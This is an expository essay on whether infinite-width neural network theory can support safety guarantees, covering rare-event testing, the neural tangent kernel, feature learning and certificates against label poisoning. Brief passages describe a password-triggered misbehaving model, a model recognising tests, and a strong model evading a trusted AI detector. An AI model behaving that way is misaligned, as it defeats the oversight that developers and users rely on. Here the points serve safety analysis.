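# Whether infinite-width network theory can support guarantees about models that learn features

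## What a guarantee about a neural network has to say

A neural network is a function made of many copies of one simple unit, the neuron. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(z, 0). The neurons sit in layers, and in the plainest design, the multilayer perceptron, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The width n of a layer is its number of neurons. The depth of a network is its number of hidden layers, those between the input and the output. With one hidden layer and a single output, the whole function is

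$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where x is the input, φ the activation function, w_i the list of weights leading into neuron i, and a_i the weight leading from that neuron to the output. A deeper network repeats the pattern, with the outputs of one layer as the inputs of the next. Large language models have a more elaborate architecture, the transformer, but layers of this kind make up much of it.

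Before training, the weights are random numbers with mean zero, which the engineer draws independently of one another (random initialisation). The factor 1/√n is there because a sum of n independent terms with mean zero typically has a size of about √n, so dividing by √n keeps the output moderate however wide the layer gets. Training then moves the weights in small steps. Write θ for all the weights together and L(θ) for the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. Gradient descent repeats the update

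$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where η is the learning rate. Nothing in this procedure is secret. As Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out, anyone who trains a network can record every weight, activation and gradient along the way. What stands in the way of a theory, they argue, is complexity: the data, the architecture and the update rule interact in a system with an enormous number of moving parts.

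Very wide networks are simpler. With random weights, the sum above has many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as n grows. In the late 2010s theorists showed that in one infinite-width limit the whole course of training reduces to a problem they could solve. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, began to take an interest in 2019. Neural networks were reputed to be matrix multiplications that nobody understood, and the theory gave a nearly complete account of at least one regime. If advanced AI would consist largely of neural networks, knowing what kinds of function training favours might help people choose safer classes of model and monitor what a model had learned. These researchers did not yet think the theory was directly useful. Seven years later, Simon and colleagues still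 list "rigorous foundations for AI safety work" among the goals of deep learning theory.

### Four choices behind any guarantee

A theorem about neural networks can be correct and hard to prove yet not help someone decide whether to release a model. The reason is usually one of four choices about what the theorem covers.

A guarantee must specify whether it applies to a given network or to an ensemble of random ones. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves that for a few fixed inputs, the outputs of a wide network with random weights follow a nearly Gaussian distribution. This result describes the ensemble, and such results can mislead about individual networks. Suppose that one network in a thousand from some training recipe is harmful on every input and the other 999 never are. The ensemble's average harm rate is 0.001, but each network's own rate is either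 0 or 1. Physicists call an average over the weights "annealed" and an average for one fixed set of weights "quenched", and a safety guarantee needs the quenched kind. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that treating a trained network as a random one would give "a terrible estimate" of its chance of catastrophic behaviour.

A guarantee must also specify whether it covers every input or allows rare exceptions. "Harmful on at most one input in a million" is weaker than "harmful on no input." A model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular thirty-character password satisfies the first guarantee under almost any natural distribution of prompts, but violates the second. Which guarantee matters depends on whether anyone has the password. Simon and colleagues observe that current theory emphasizes accurate average-case predictions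 over rigorous worst-case bounds, so a guarantee from that theory will most likely be about average inputs.

Error can be additive or relative. An additive error of at most 0.001 is excellent for an event with probability 0.3. For an event with probability one in a billion, estimates of 0 and 0.0009 both meet that standard, but neither is useful. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of probabilities 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which squared error, an additive measure, barely distinguishes. Yet if a model answers billions of queries a day, an event with probability 10⁻¹⁰ will turn up within days, whereas one with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ will almost certainly never happen.

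The last choice is between a proof for a stated width n and a proof that holds only as n goes to infinity. Celli's paper has both. It restates an earlier theorem that random networks converge to a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian) as their widths go to infinity. That theorem doesn't give the width needed for any particular accuracy, such as 1%. Celli's own bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, with constants that depend on the depth, the activation function and the other settings, so a reader can compute the bound for a specific width such as n = 4,096.

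Real theorems mix these choices. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that uses the weights of one network to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs. But the theorem bounds the squared error averaged over a random draw of the weights, for a fixed depth, as n goes to infinity. By Markov's inequality, at most one random network in a hundred can have a squared error more than a hundred times the average. A trained network is not a random draw, so the theorem does not rule out its being one of the exceptions.

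### The quantity to bound

Wu and Hilton give the target a formal shape. Let M be the model, D a probability distribution over inputs, and C a detector that returns 1 if an output is harmful and 0 if it is not. The quantity to bound is

$$p = \Pr_{x\sim D}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right].$$

In the Alignment Research Center's running example, M is an engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action, and the detector C flags any action that would lead to large-scale harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) allows the detector to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. If C is itself a neural network, then C and M together form one larger network whose output is 0 or 1, and p is the average output of that network. Wide-network theory looks relevant because it can sometimes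 calculate average outputs.

The number p depends on the evaluation as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that changing the scoring rule or the way prompts are chosen changes the harm rate even when the model stays the same. The source of randomness also varies between studies. Wu and Hilton draw the prompt at random, while Nazeri and colleagues fix the prompt and take the probability over the model's random choice of each next word.

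### How far testing gets

The obvious way to learn p is to draw N inputs from D, run the model on them and count the failures. Suppose there are none. If the tests are independent, a model with harm rate p produces a clean run with probability (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

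because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. Statisticians know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, commended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, for which the 3 becomes about 3.7.)

A million tests without a failure bound the harm rate at three in a million. If the true rate is one in a billion, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so a clean run is nearly certain in advance, and the bound is 3,000 times the true rate. At a billion queries a day, the model would cause about one harmful event daily, while the bound allows up to 3,000. A perfectly safe model would also pass. Kaur measures evidence by how much likelier a result is under one hypothesis than under another, and by this measure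 the clean tests favour "perfectly safe" over "one in a billion" by a factor of only 1.001. Existing benchmarks are far smaller. Passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, shows only that the rate is below 0.57%.

Getting the bound on the failure rate down to one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. A model whose rate is exactly one in a billion would pass such a trial only 5% of the time, so a model must be much safer than its developer's claim to be likely to pass. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with ten thousand copies. Repairing bugs as they appeared did not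 make testing feasible either. One program would need 23 bugs removed to reach the required reliability, and finding the last of them would take around 340,000 years.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft because the tests don't have to run in real time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, describes models that receive billions of queries a day, and a company that can serve that many could in principle run three billion tests. But it would also have to run a careful detector on each one, and an event ten times rarer would require ten times as many tests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats the whole range of probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ as out of reach for plain sampling. The three-billion figure also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which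 is doubtful if the model can recognise a test.

Looking inside the model might work better than sampling alone. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a toy case in which C returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If we know from the model's structure that the conditions are independent, the answer is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate the three factors. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. The saving depends on independence, which someone has to establish from the weights. There are also rigorous methods that cannot show that a model is safe. Nazeri and colleagues, for example, steer a model towards harmful continuations and add up the probabilities of those they find. The sum is a proven lower bound on p, so it can only show that a model is unsafe.

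### The argument from width

Wide-network theory suggests another way to an upper bound. Let p_n be the harm probability of the real network, with width n, and p_∞ the harm probability of its infinite-width limit. Then

$$p_n \le p_\infty + |p_n - p_\infty|.$$

Anyone who can calculate the first term and bound the second has a guarantee about the real network, without having to find a failure or wait for one. This works only if five things are true.

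1. The limit has the safety property, meaning that p_∞ is small. Being able to solve the limit does not make it safe: a system can be perfectly predictable and predictably harmful.
2. The real network is close to the limit. The closeness has to hold for the network in question, or at least for all but a known fraction of the networks that the same training could have produced.
3. The limit covers the architecture, the data and the training procedure that the developer actually used.
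4. The closeness is fine enough for rare events.
5. Someone can specify the harmful event and the inputs, so that C and D stand for the harm people fear and the situations the model will meet.

The third premise is difficult to establish because a network can approach different infinite-width limits, depending on how its weights and learning rates scale with its width n. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) distinguishes a kernel regime, in which the hidden layers' features stay as they were at initialisation, from a mean-field regime, in which they change during training. Practical models learn features, so a theorem about the kernel regime may not apply to them.

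The fourth premise is demanding. Suppose someone proved that the harm probability of a given trained network of width n = 10,000 differs from the limit's by at most 1/√n, or 0.01. (Celli's bounds shrink at this rate, but they concern random, untrained networks.) Even if the limit were perfectly safe, this would only guarantee that the real network's harm rate is at most 1%. By the rule of three, 300 tests without harm give the same bound with about 95% confidence.

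The fifth premise does not depend on width. The Alignment Research Center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector, which examines each of the stronger model's actions with extra time and the chance to ask questions. If the detector catches a kind of catastrophe only rarely, a good estimate of p would still reflect it. But if the detector can never recognise some harmful actions, and the stronger model can identify which ones, p can be zero for a dangerous model. The distribution D can also leave out dangerous cases. A model might cause harm only when it receives an input that its testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that someone could solve later. A bound on p over the testers' inputs would no longer apply once the model received that solution.

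## The kernel limit, in which features stay fixed

The argument from width needs a solvable limit, and the kernel limit has a complete solution. A trained network's prediction at any input is an explicit formula in the training data, which a short program can evaluate without training a network. However, the hidden layers still compute what they did at random initialisation, which restricts what the model can learn from a realistic amount of data.

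### Random networks become Gaussian

Take the network with one hidden layer from the previous section, draw every weight independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and fix a few inputs x₁, …, x_m. The list of outputs at those inputs is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\big(\phi(w_i\cdot x_1),\ \ldots,\ \phi(w_i\cdot x_m)\big),$$

a sum of n independent random vectors with the same distribution, divided by √n. By the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian vector with mean zero, so only the covariance is left to find. Products of terms from two different neurons average to zero, because their output weights are independent. What remains is

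$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\phi(w\cdot x)\,\phi(w\cdot x')\big].$$

All the randomness here is in the weights.

A deeper network needs the same step once per layer. Neurons in the second hidden layer all read the same first layer, so at finite width the sums they receive depend on one another. In the limit those sums are jointly Gaussian with zero covariance, which for Gaussians means independence, and the central limit theorem applies again. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, derive the resulting recursion. Without constant offsets and with Gaussian first-layer weights, it reads

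$$K^{(0)}(x,x') = x\cdot x', \qquad K^{(\ell)}(x,x') = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\phi(v)\big],$$

where (u, v) is a Gaussian pair whose variances and covariance come from K^(ℓ−1). For ReLU the expectation has a closed form,

$$K^{(\ell)}(x,x') = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{K^{(\ell-1)}(x,x)\,K^{(\ell-1)}(x',x')}\,\big[\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big],$$

where cos θ is the correlation one layer below. Two perpendicular inputs start with correlation 0. After one ReLU layer it is 0.32, and after two it is 0.49. The same argument covers convolutional layers and the attention layers of transformers, provided the weights are independent and scaled suitably with width.

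### Training as a linear equation

So far the network is untrained. To follow training, replace the network by its first-order expansion in the weights around their initial values θ₀:

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This model is linear in θ but still non-linear in x. Its features are the entries of the gradient at initialisation, one number per weight, and they are fixed before any data arrive. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of these features at two inputs:

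$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

Now train on examples (x_α, y_α) with the squared loss L = ½ Σ (f(x_α) − y_α)², in steps small enough to treat time as continuous. The weights move at the rate −η∇L. By the chain rule the output at any input x moves at the rate

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = -\eta\sum_{\alpha}\Theta(x,x_\alpha)\,\big(f_t(x_\alpha)-y_\alpha\big).$$

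If the prediction at x_α is too high, training lowers the prediction at x in proportion to Θ(x, x_α), so the kernel acts as a measure of how similar two inputs are. Since Θ is constant, the equation is linear. Write X and y for all the training inputs and labels, and Θ without arguments for the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The solution is

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I - e^{-\eta\Theta t}\big)\big(y - f_0(X)\big).$$

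The real network obeys the same training equation at every width, except that its kernel depends on the current weights and so changes with them. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that in the infinite-width limit, the kernel at initialisation converges to a fixed function and stays there throughout training. This function depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the random draw. Both results assume that depth stays fixed as width grows. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Hanin and Nica, 2019) showed that the kernel of a ReLU network stays random if depth grows in proportion to width.

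### A worked prediction

For one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and inputs of length 1 at an angle θ, the limiting kernel is

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{2\pi}\big[\sin\theta + 2(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big].$$

An input has similarity 1 with itself. Take two perpendicular training inputs, x₁ with label +1 and x₂ with label −1, and a test input x between them, 30° from x₁ and 60° from x₂. The formula gives Θ(x₁, x₂) = 0.159, Θ(x, x₁) = 0.801 and Θ(x, x₂) = 0.471. Inverting the two-by-two matrix and letting t go to infinity gives

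$$f_\infty(x) = 0.745\,y_1 + 0.353\,y_2 + \big[f_0(x) - 0.745\,f_0(x_1) - 0.353\,f_0(x_2)\big].$$

With these labels the first two terms come to 0.39. The bracket is the random initial function's contribution, which averages to zero over initialisations. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) derives the variance of this contribution in general from the covariance K of the untrained network. Here the standard deviation is 0.23. We can therefore calculate, without training any networks, that the outputs at x of very wide networks trained on these two examples would follow a Gaussian with mean 0.39 and standard deviation 0.23, and that about 4% of them would be negative.

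### Why the features freeze

A wide network can fit its data while its weights barely move, because its output sums many small changes. In the network with one hidden layer, the gradient with respect to w_i carries the factor 1/√n from the output sum, so training moves each w_i, and the neuron's input w_i·x, by about 1/√n. The neuron's contribution to the output carries another factor of 1/√n, so that contribution changes by about 1/n. Gradient descent pushes all n contributions in directions that reduce the same error, so their changes add up to order one, whereas random changes would mostly cancel. With n = 10,000, each hidden neuron's input shifts by roughly 1%, while the output can go from 0 to 1.

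Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan explain in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (2024) that in deeper networks the individual weights between hidden layers move even less, by about 1/n. Lee and colleagues measured both rates in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. Weights next to the input and output changed by a fraction of about 1/√n, and those between hidden layers by about 1/n.

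Jacot and colleagues point out that small movements in the lower layers collectively help to fit the data, and the kernel has a separate term for these layers. But the representation stays fixed, meaning that the similarity of any two inputs, as measured by the hidden layer's activations, is the same at the end of training as at the start. This results from the scaling, not from width alone. Dividing the output by a further √n, and raising the learning rate to match, lets the hidden layers change by an order-one amount however wide they are.

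### What the theory proves

The best-known result is that the training loss converges to zero. The formula for f_t shows that the error on the training inputs shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηλt), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix (0.841 in the example), so the error goes to zero if λ is positive. Jacot and colleagues proved that λ is positive for distinct inputs of length 1 and any activation function that has bounded slope and is not a polynomial. Lee and colleagues proved that, with a small enough learning rate, a finite network stays within about 1/√n of its linearised version throughout training.

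One of the four choices behind this guarantee is attractive, because in the limit the result holds for essentially every network the recipe can produce, not just on average. It covers every training example but no other inputs. The error is additive. The finite-width version holds once n is "sufficiently large", and its constants depend on the kernel and the data, so it does not certify a network of width 4,096 until someone works those constants out. The theorem also holds regardless of what the labels are. If some training examples reward a harmful answer, the limit fits that answer perfectly, so convergence does not support the premise that the limit is safe.

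Generalisation bounds reach beyond the training set. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates one, due to Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu, for a network of depth L trained by stochastic gradient descent (which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time). With m training examples, the bound is of order

$$L\,\sqrt{\frac{y^{\top}\Theta^{-1}y}{m}}.$$

The quantity under the root is small when inputs that are similar under the kernel have similar labels. In the example, yᵀΘ⁻¹y is 2.4 for opposite labels and 1.7 for equal ones. For wide enough networks, such a bound holds with high probability over the random weights and data. It is additive, and it limits only the average error on fresh inputs from the training distribution, so rare exceptions are still possible. It is much too weak for rare harm. Even if everything in the bound except m equaled 1, getting it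 down to one in a billion would take 10¹⁸ training examples, whereas by the rule of three, three billion tests without a failure would be enough.

The Gaussian distribution of trained predictions is the most detailed of the three results. It holds only as n goes to infinity, and it applies to any finite list of inputs chosen in advance. In that limit it is exact, including the tails, so it gives even the probability of a very unusual prediction with no relative error. But it describes an ensemble of networks with different random initialisations, so the 4% in the example is a fraction of networks, not the fraction of queries on which one network fails.

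The kernel limit can also predict the output of a single trained network, not just the statistics of the ensemble. The bracket in the worked prediction contains only the untrained network's outputs, so anyone who kept the initial weights can substitute those three numbers and get that network's trained prediction. At finite width, the same calculation uses that network's own kernel, and a theorem by Lee and colleagues puts the error at about 1/√n. Later researchers used this quenched (single-network) result to build certificates, for example against poisoned training data.

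### What a fixed kernel cannot learn cheaply

A model with fixed features must rely on similarities between inputs that were chosen before training. This severely limits its performance on some tasks. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) shows why with a short counting argument.

Let the inputs be uniformly random lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. A k-sparse parity is the product of k of these coordinates. There are C(d, k) of them (the number of ways to choose k things from d), each has average square 1, and any two are uncorrelated. After m training examples, a kernel method returns a function of the form Σ c_α Θ(x, x_α). The labels affect only the m coefficients, so the answer lies in a space of at most m dimensions that was settled before the method saw any label. Such a space can hold at most m units of squared length, to be shared among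 C(d, k) perpendicular functions of length 1. The squared error, averaged over the parities, is therefore at least 1 − m/C(d, k). To bring it down to ε, a kernel method needs

$$m \ge (1-\varepsilon)\binom{d}{k}$$

examples. This holds for every fixed kernel, not just the NTK. (The NTK solution also contains the initial function, but that does not depend on the labels either and does not help.)

A lower bound for kernels is only half of a separation. The other half has to show that networks do better, and Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, proved it for targets such as

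$$f(x) = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3,$$

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are three of the d coordinates and the learner does not know which. Any fixed kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn all such functions, because the last term alone is a 3-sparse parity. For a network with one hidden layer, in a scaling that lets features change, the theorem reads as follows. For every ε > 0 there is a constant C such that, whenever d ≥ C and the width is between C and e^d, stochastic gradient descent on C·d fresh examples reaches test error ε with probability at least 9/10, whichever coordinates matter. (It requires a smooth activation function with suitable derivatives at zero, and the learning rates may depend on the target.) Doubling d doubles the number of examples for the network and multiplies it by about eight for the kernel.

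The network learns the target one coordinate at a time. At first only the term z₁ produces a consistent gradient, so the hidden weights on that coordinate grow. Once the hidden neurons respond to z₁, the term z₁z₂ produces a gradient on the second coordinate, and the last term then does the same for the third. Each step needs hidden weights that have already moved by an order-one amount, which the kernel limit rules out. This process fails if the target lacks an intermediate term. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the weights on the second and third coordinates stay at zero in the limiting dynamics.

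For staircases whose number of terms P grows slowly enough with d, the network still needs only polynomially many examples in d, while every kernel method needs superpolynomially many. Abbe and colleagues state that their proof technique gives a number of examples that grows with P like e^(e^P), which is already about 500 million at P = 3, so the proved advantage appears only for very large d. In their simulation, however, a network with only 100 neurons learned a four-term staircase at d = 100, picking up the terms in order.

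*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) gives another example besides staircases, targets that depend on the input through a single unknown direction. Gradient descent on a single neuron of the right form learns these from about d log d examples. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) examples, kernels that treat all directions alike, such as the NTK of an ordinary random network, in effect fit only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ. For a typical non-polynomial target, some error therefore remains when the number of examples is any fixed power of d.

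Trained networks do not outperform kernels on every target. Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, compared an NTK with trained networks on smooth cosine waves. With 5,000 examples, the kernel's error was about 10⁻¹¹ and the network's about 10⁻⁷. Some targets are hard for both. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) notes that standard gradient training fails on the product of all d coordinates even for moderate d. For sparse parities, which lack a staircase structure, the network's advantage over kernels may be modest when each example is used once. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that training time grows roughly as d^k for k of at least 2, the same power as in the kernel's bound.

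Repeated passes over the same examples can do better than that. Ganguli and Constantinescu trained a network of width 512 this way on a parity of four coordinates out of 30. With 10,000 examples, its test error was 3 × 10⁻⁷, while the kernel's was 1.01, no better than the error of 1 from always answering 0. Their kernel was that of a deeper network, but the choice hardly matters, because by Hsu's bound no kernel could have averaged an error below 0.63 over the C(30, 4) = 27,405 parities of this kind.

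Suppose a detector marks any output above ½ as harmful. The trained network would trigger it on half of all inputs, while a model that always answers 0 would never trigger it. A guarantee that the harm rate is near zero would be correct for the kernel limit, but the correction |p_n − p_∞| would be about one half.

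## Guarantees already drawn from the kernel limit

A fixed kernel cannot learn parities from a realistic amount of data, but it suits many other tasks. For those tasks, the first premise of the argument from width, that the limit is safe, looks more promising. Researchers have used the kernel limit to obtain two results that testing could not establish in practice. They have calculated exactly how many training labels an attacker would have to corrupt to change a given prediction, and they have bounded the average output of trained networks at every possible input, however far from the training data.

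### Counting corrupted labels

A label-flipping attack changes the labels of some training examples but not their inputs. A certificate against the attack guarantees that a particular prediction would stay the same after any r such changes. Checking this by brute force would require retraining the network on every possible set of corrupted labels. With 50,000 training images in ten classes, there are about 10¹¹ such sets for two flips alone.

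The kernel limit replaces these training runs with a formula. Suppose the network trains on the squared loss with a penalty of strength λ on large weights. Its prediction at x, averaged over initialisations, is then

$$f(x) = \sum_\alpha h_\alpha(x)\,y_\alpha, \qquad h(x) = (\Theta+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

Each h_α is the influence of one training label on the prediction at x. In the previous section's worked prediction, where λ was zero, the two influences were 0.745 and 0.353. The influences depend on the inputs but not on the labels. With labels of +1 and −1, flipping y_α therefore changes the prediction by exactly −2h_α y_α and leaves every other contribution unchanged.

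Suppose five training examples contribute 0.4, 0.35, 0.25, 0.2 and −0.2, so the score is 1.0 and the predicted class is +1. Flipping the first label does more damage than any other single flip, but it only lowers the score to 0.2. Flipping the second label as well lowers it to −0.5 and changes the class. So no single flip can change the prediction, but some pairs can. The same calculation works for thousands of examples by sorting the contributions and adding them from the largest down until the total exceeds half the score. No other set of the same size could lower the score more, so this gives the exact minimum number of flips needed to change the class.

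Classifiers often train on a different loss. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), falls to zero once the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. A very wide network that trains on it, with a penalty on its output weights, ends up with the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier whose score has the form

$$f(x) = \sum_\alpha c_\alpha\,y_\alpha\,\Theta(x,x_\alpha), \qquad 0\le c_\alpha\le c_{\max}.$$

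Training determines the coefficients c_α, and the engineer sets the cap c_max. A single flip can now change all the coefficients, so the simple count fails.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, solved this problem exactly. They wrote the conditions that the trained coefficients must satisfy as linear constraints, and added yes-or-no variables for the attacker's choices. An optimiser then searches for a set of label flips that changes the prediction. If it proves that no such set exists, the prediction is safe. This was the first exact certificate against poisoned training data for neural networks. The search is NP-hard, and its running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

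They therefore applied it to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, from only a few labelled nodes. One test used a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation network with 20 labelled papers. For the most robust architecture, 79% of the test predictions were correct and could not be changed by any single flip. For a multilayer perceptron, which ignores the citations, the figure was 23%. With four flips, the method could not certify any predictions for any architecture.

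Those figures are for an attacker who can choose a different set of flips for each test paper, whereas a real attacker corrupts the training set once. A second version of the search looks for the single set of flips that changes the most predictions. With it, Sabanayagam and colleagues could guarantee that between 38% and 46% of the predictions would stay the same after four flips, depending on the graph network. This search took 4.2 hours on average and, in rare cases, up to three days.

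### From twenty labels to fifty thousand

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, avoided the exponential cost by choosing a small cap. In an SVM, a coefficient rises for as long as its example has a positive hinge loss, that is, while y_α f(x_α) is below 1. If

$$c_{\max}\sum_\beta|\Theta(x_\alpha,x_\beta)|\le 1$$

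for every training example, no training score can exceed 1, so every coefficient rises to the cap whatever the labels are. The prediction becomes a vote in which each training label counts in proportion to its input's similarity to x, and the simple count works again.

This method is fast enough for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes. A single SVM still had some predictions certified against 1,000 flips, 2% of the training labels. An older defence, by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, splits the training set into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Its certificate assumes that one flip can change any classifier's vote. Each changed vote can narrow the gap between two classes by two, so a vote among 1,000 classifiers can certify at most 500 flips.

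Mohgaonkar and colleagues kept the vote but calculated how many flips each classifier withstands. With squared loss and a strong penalty on large weights, splitting the data into ten parts gave a median of 219 certified flips over the correctly classified test images, against 173 for 1,000 parts. They reported a gain of up to 26.5% while training a hundredth as many classifiers. On handwritten digits, 12 parts certified a median of 356 flips and 1,200 parts only 82. With a weak penalty, a few flips could change even a classifier with plenty of data, and calculating how many each one withstands gained little. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took between five seconds and two minutes on average, depending on the number of parts.

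The certified CIFAR-10 model is an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no activation function, which amounts to a linear classifier. Its inputs are features that an ordinary finite network had already learned from the images using SimCLR, a training method that needs no labels. Label flips cannot affect these features, so it is legitimate to certify only the classifier against them. But the certificate does not analyse the network that did all the feature learning, and an attacker who altered the images could change what that network learned.

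Altered inputs are a harder problem because they change the kernel itself. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) bounded how far each entry of the kernel could move and then checked predictions against every kernel within those bounds. As a result, their method never certifies a fragile prediction of the limiting model, but it can fail to certify a robust one. It also covers backdoors, where the attacker alters both the training data and the test input.

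### Bounded outputs far from the data

In a ReLU network without constant offsets, multiplying the input by 1,000 multiplies the output by 1,000. In the earlier worked prediction, the mean output of 0.39 at x becomes about 390 at 1,000x. Such growth can be dangerous. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) imagine a network that sets the voltages of a robot arm from camera images and receives brighter pixels than any in its training data.

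For some training sets, the mean output of an infinitely wide, fully connected network is provably unbounded if the network has no Layer Norm. A Layer Norm, a standard operation in transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Adding one anywhere in the network keeps the mean output bounded, whatever the training set.

The proof starts from Θ(x, x), the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. Without a Layer Norm, this grows without limit as x gets longer. With one, Θ(x, x) becomes a ratio whose top and bottom grow at the same rate, so it never exceeds some constant κ. Two vectors of length at most √κ have an inner product of at most κ, so no input can have a similarity above κ to any training example. The mean prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, with weights b = Θ⁻¹y that the training data fix once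 and for all. Hence

$$\big|\mathbb{E}f(x)\big|\le\kappa\sum_\alpha|b_\alpha|\quad\text{for every } x.$$

The theorem assumes infinite width, training to convergence on the squared loss, and a kernel matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is positive. The activation function must scale as a power of its input, with an exponent greater than ½. ReLU scales this way exactly, and an extension covers functions that do so only for large inputs, such as GELU, which is common in language models.

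Layer Norm gives a weaker guarantee even without any theory of training. Its output has length √n whatever the input, and the later layers are continuous, so any finite, fully connected network that contains a Layer Norm has a bounded output. But the bound depends on the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that in some networks, weights that minimise the training loss can give arbitrarily large outputs, so no single bound covers them all. Their theorem gives a bound that depends only on the architecture and the training data, because it describes where gradient descent ends up from a random start.

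The bound has two weaknesses as a guarantee about a given network. First, it applies to the average over initialisations, and an individual network also has a random part. Second, the proof lets the width go to infinity separately for each input. The required width there grows with the square of the input's length, so an input 1,000 times longer could need a network a million times wider, and no finite width is enough for every input.

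Small networks did behave as the theory predicts. Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on sine, straight-line and quadratic data. Outside the training range, the predictions of networks without a Layer Norm continued in a straight line, while those of networks with one levelled off. The researchers then trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins from nine measurements, using only proteins with a small surface area. On larger proteins, the networks explained 50% of the variance with a Layer Norm and 31% without, although they had performed almost equally on small ones. A Layer Norm also helped networks estimate age from photographs of people from ethnic groups absent from the training data. These experiments measured accuracy and did not check the numerical bound. A bounded prediction can still be wrong, for example when it levels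 off but the true trend keeps rising.

### What finite width does to a certificate

Both label-flipping papers carry their certificates over to real networks with the same result. If n is the width of the narrowest layer, the network's output differs from the SVM's by at most

$$K\,\frac{\ln n}{\sqrt n}\quad\text{with probability at least}\quad 1-e^{-cn},$$

where K and c are positive constants that do not depend on n. Without K, the expression is about 0.09 for n = 10,000 and about 0.014 for n = 1,000,000. A hundredfold increase in width shrinks it by a factor of less than seven.

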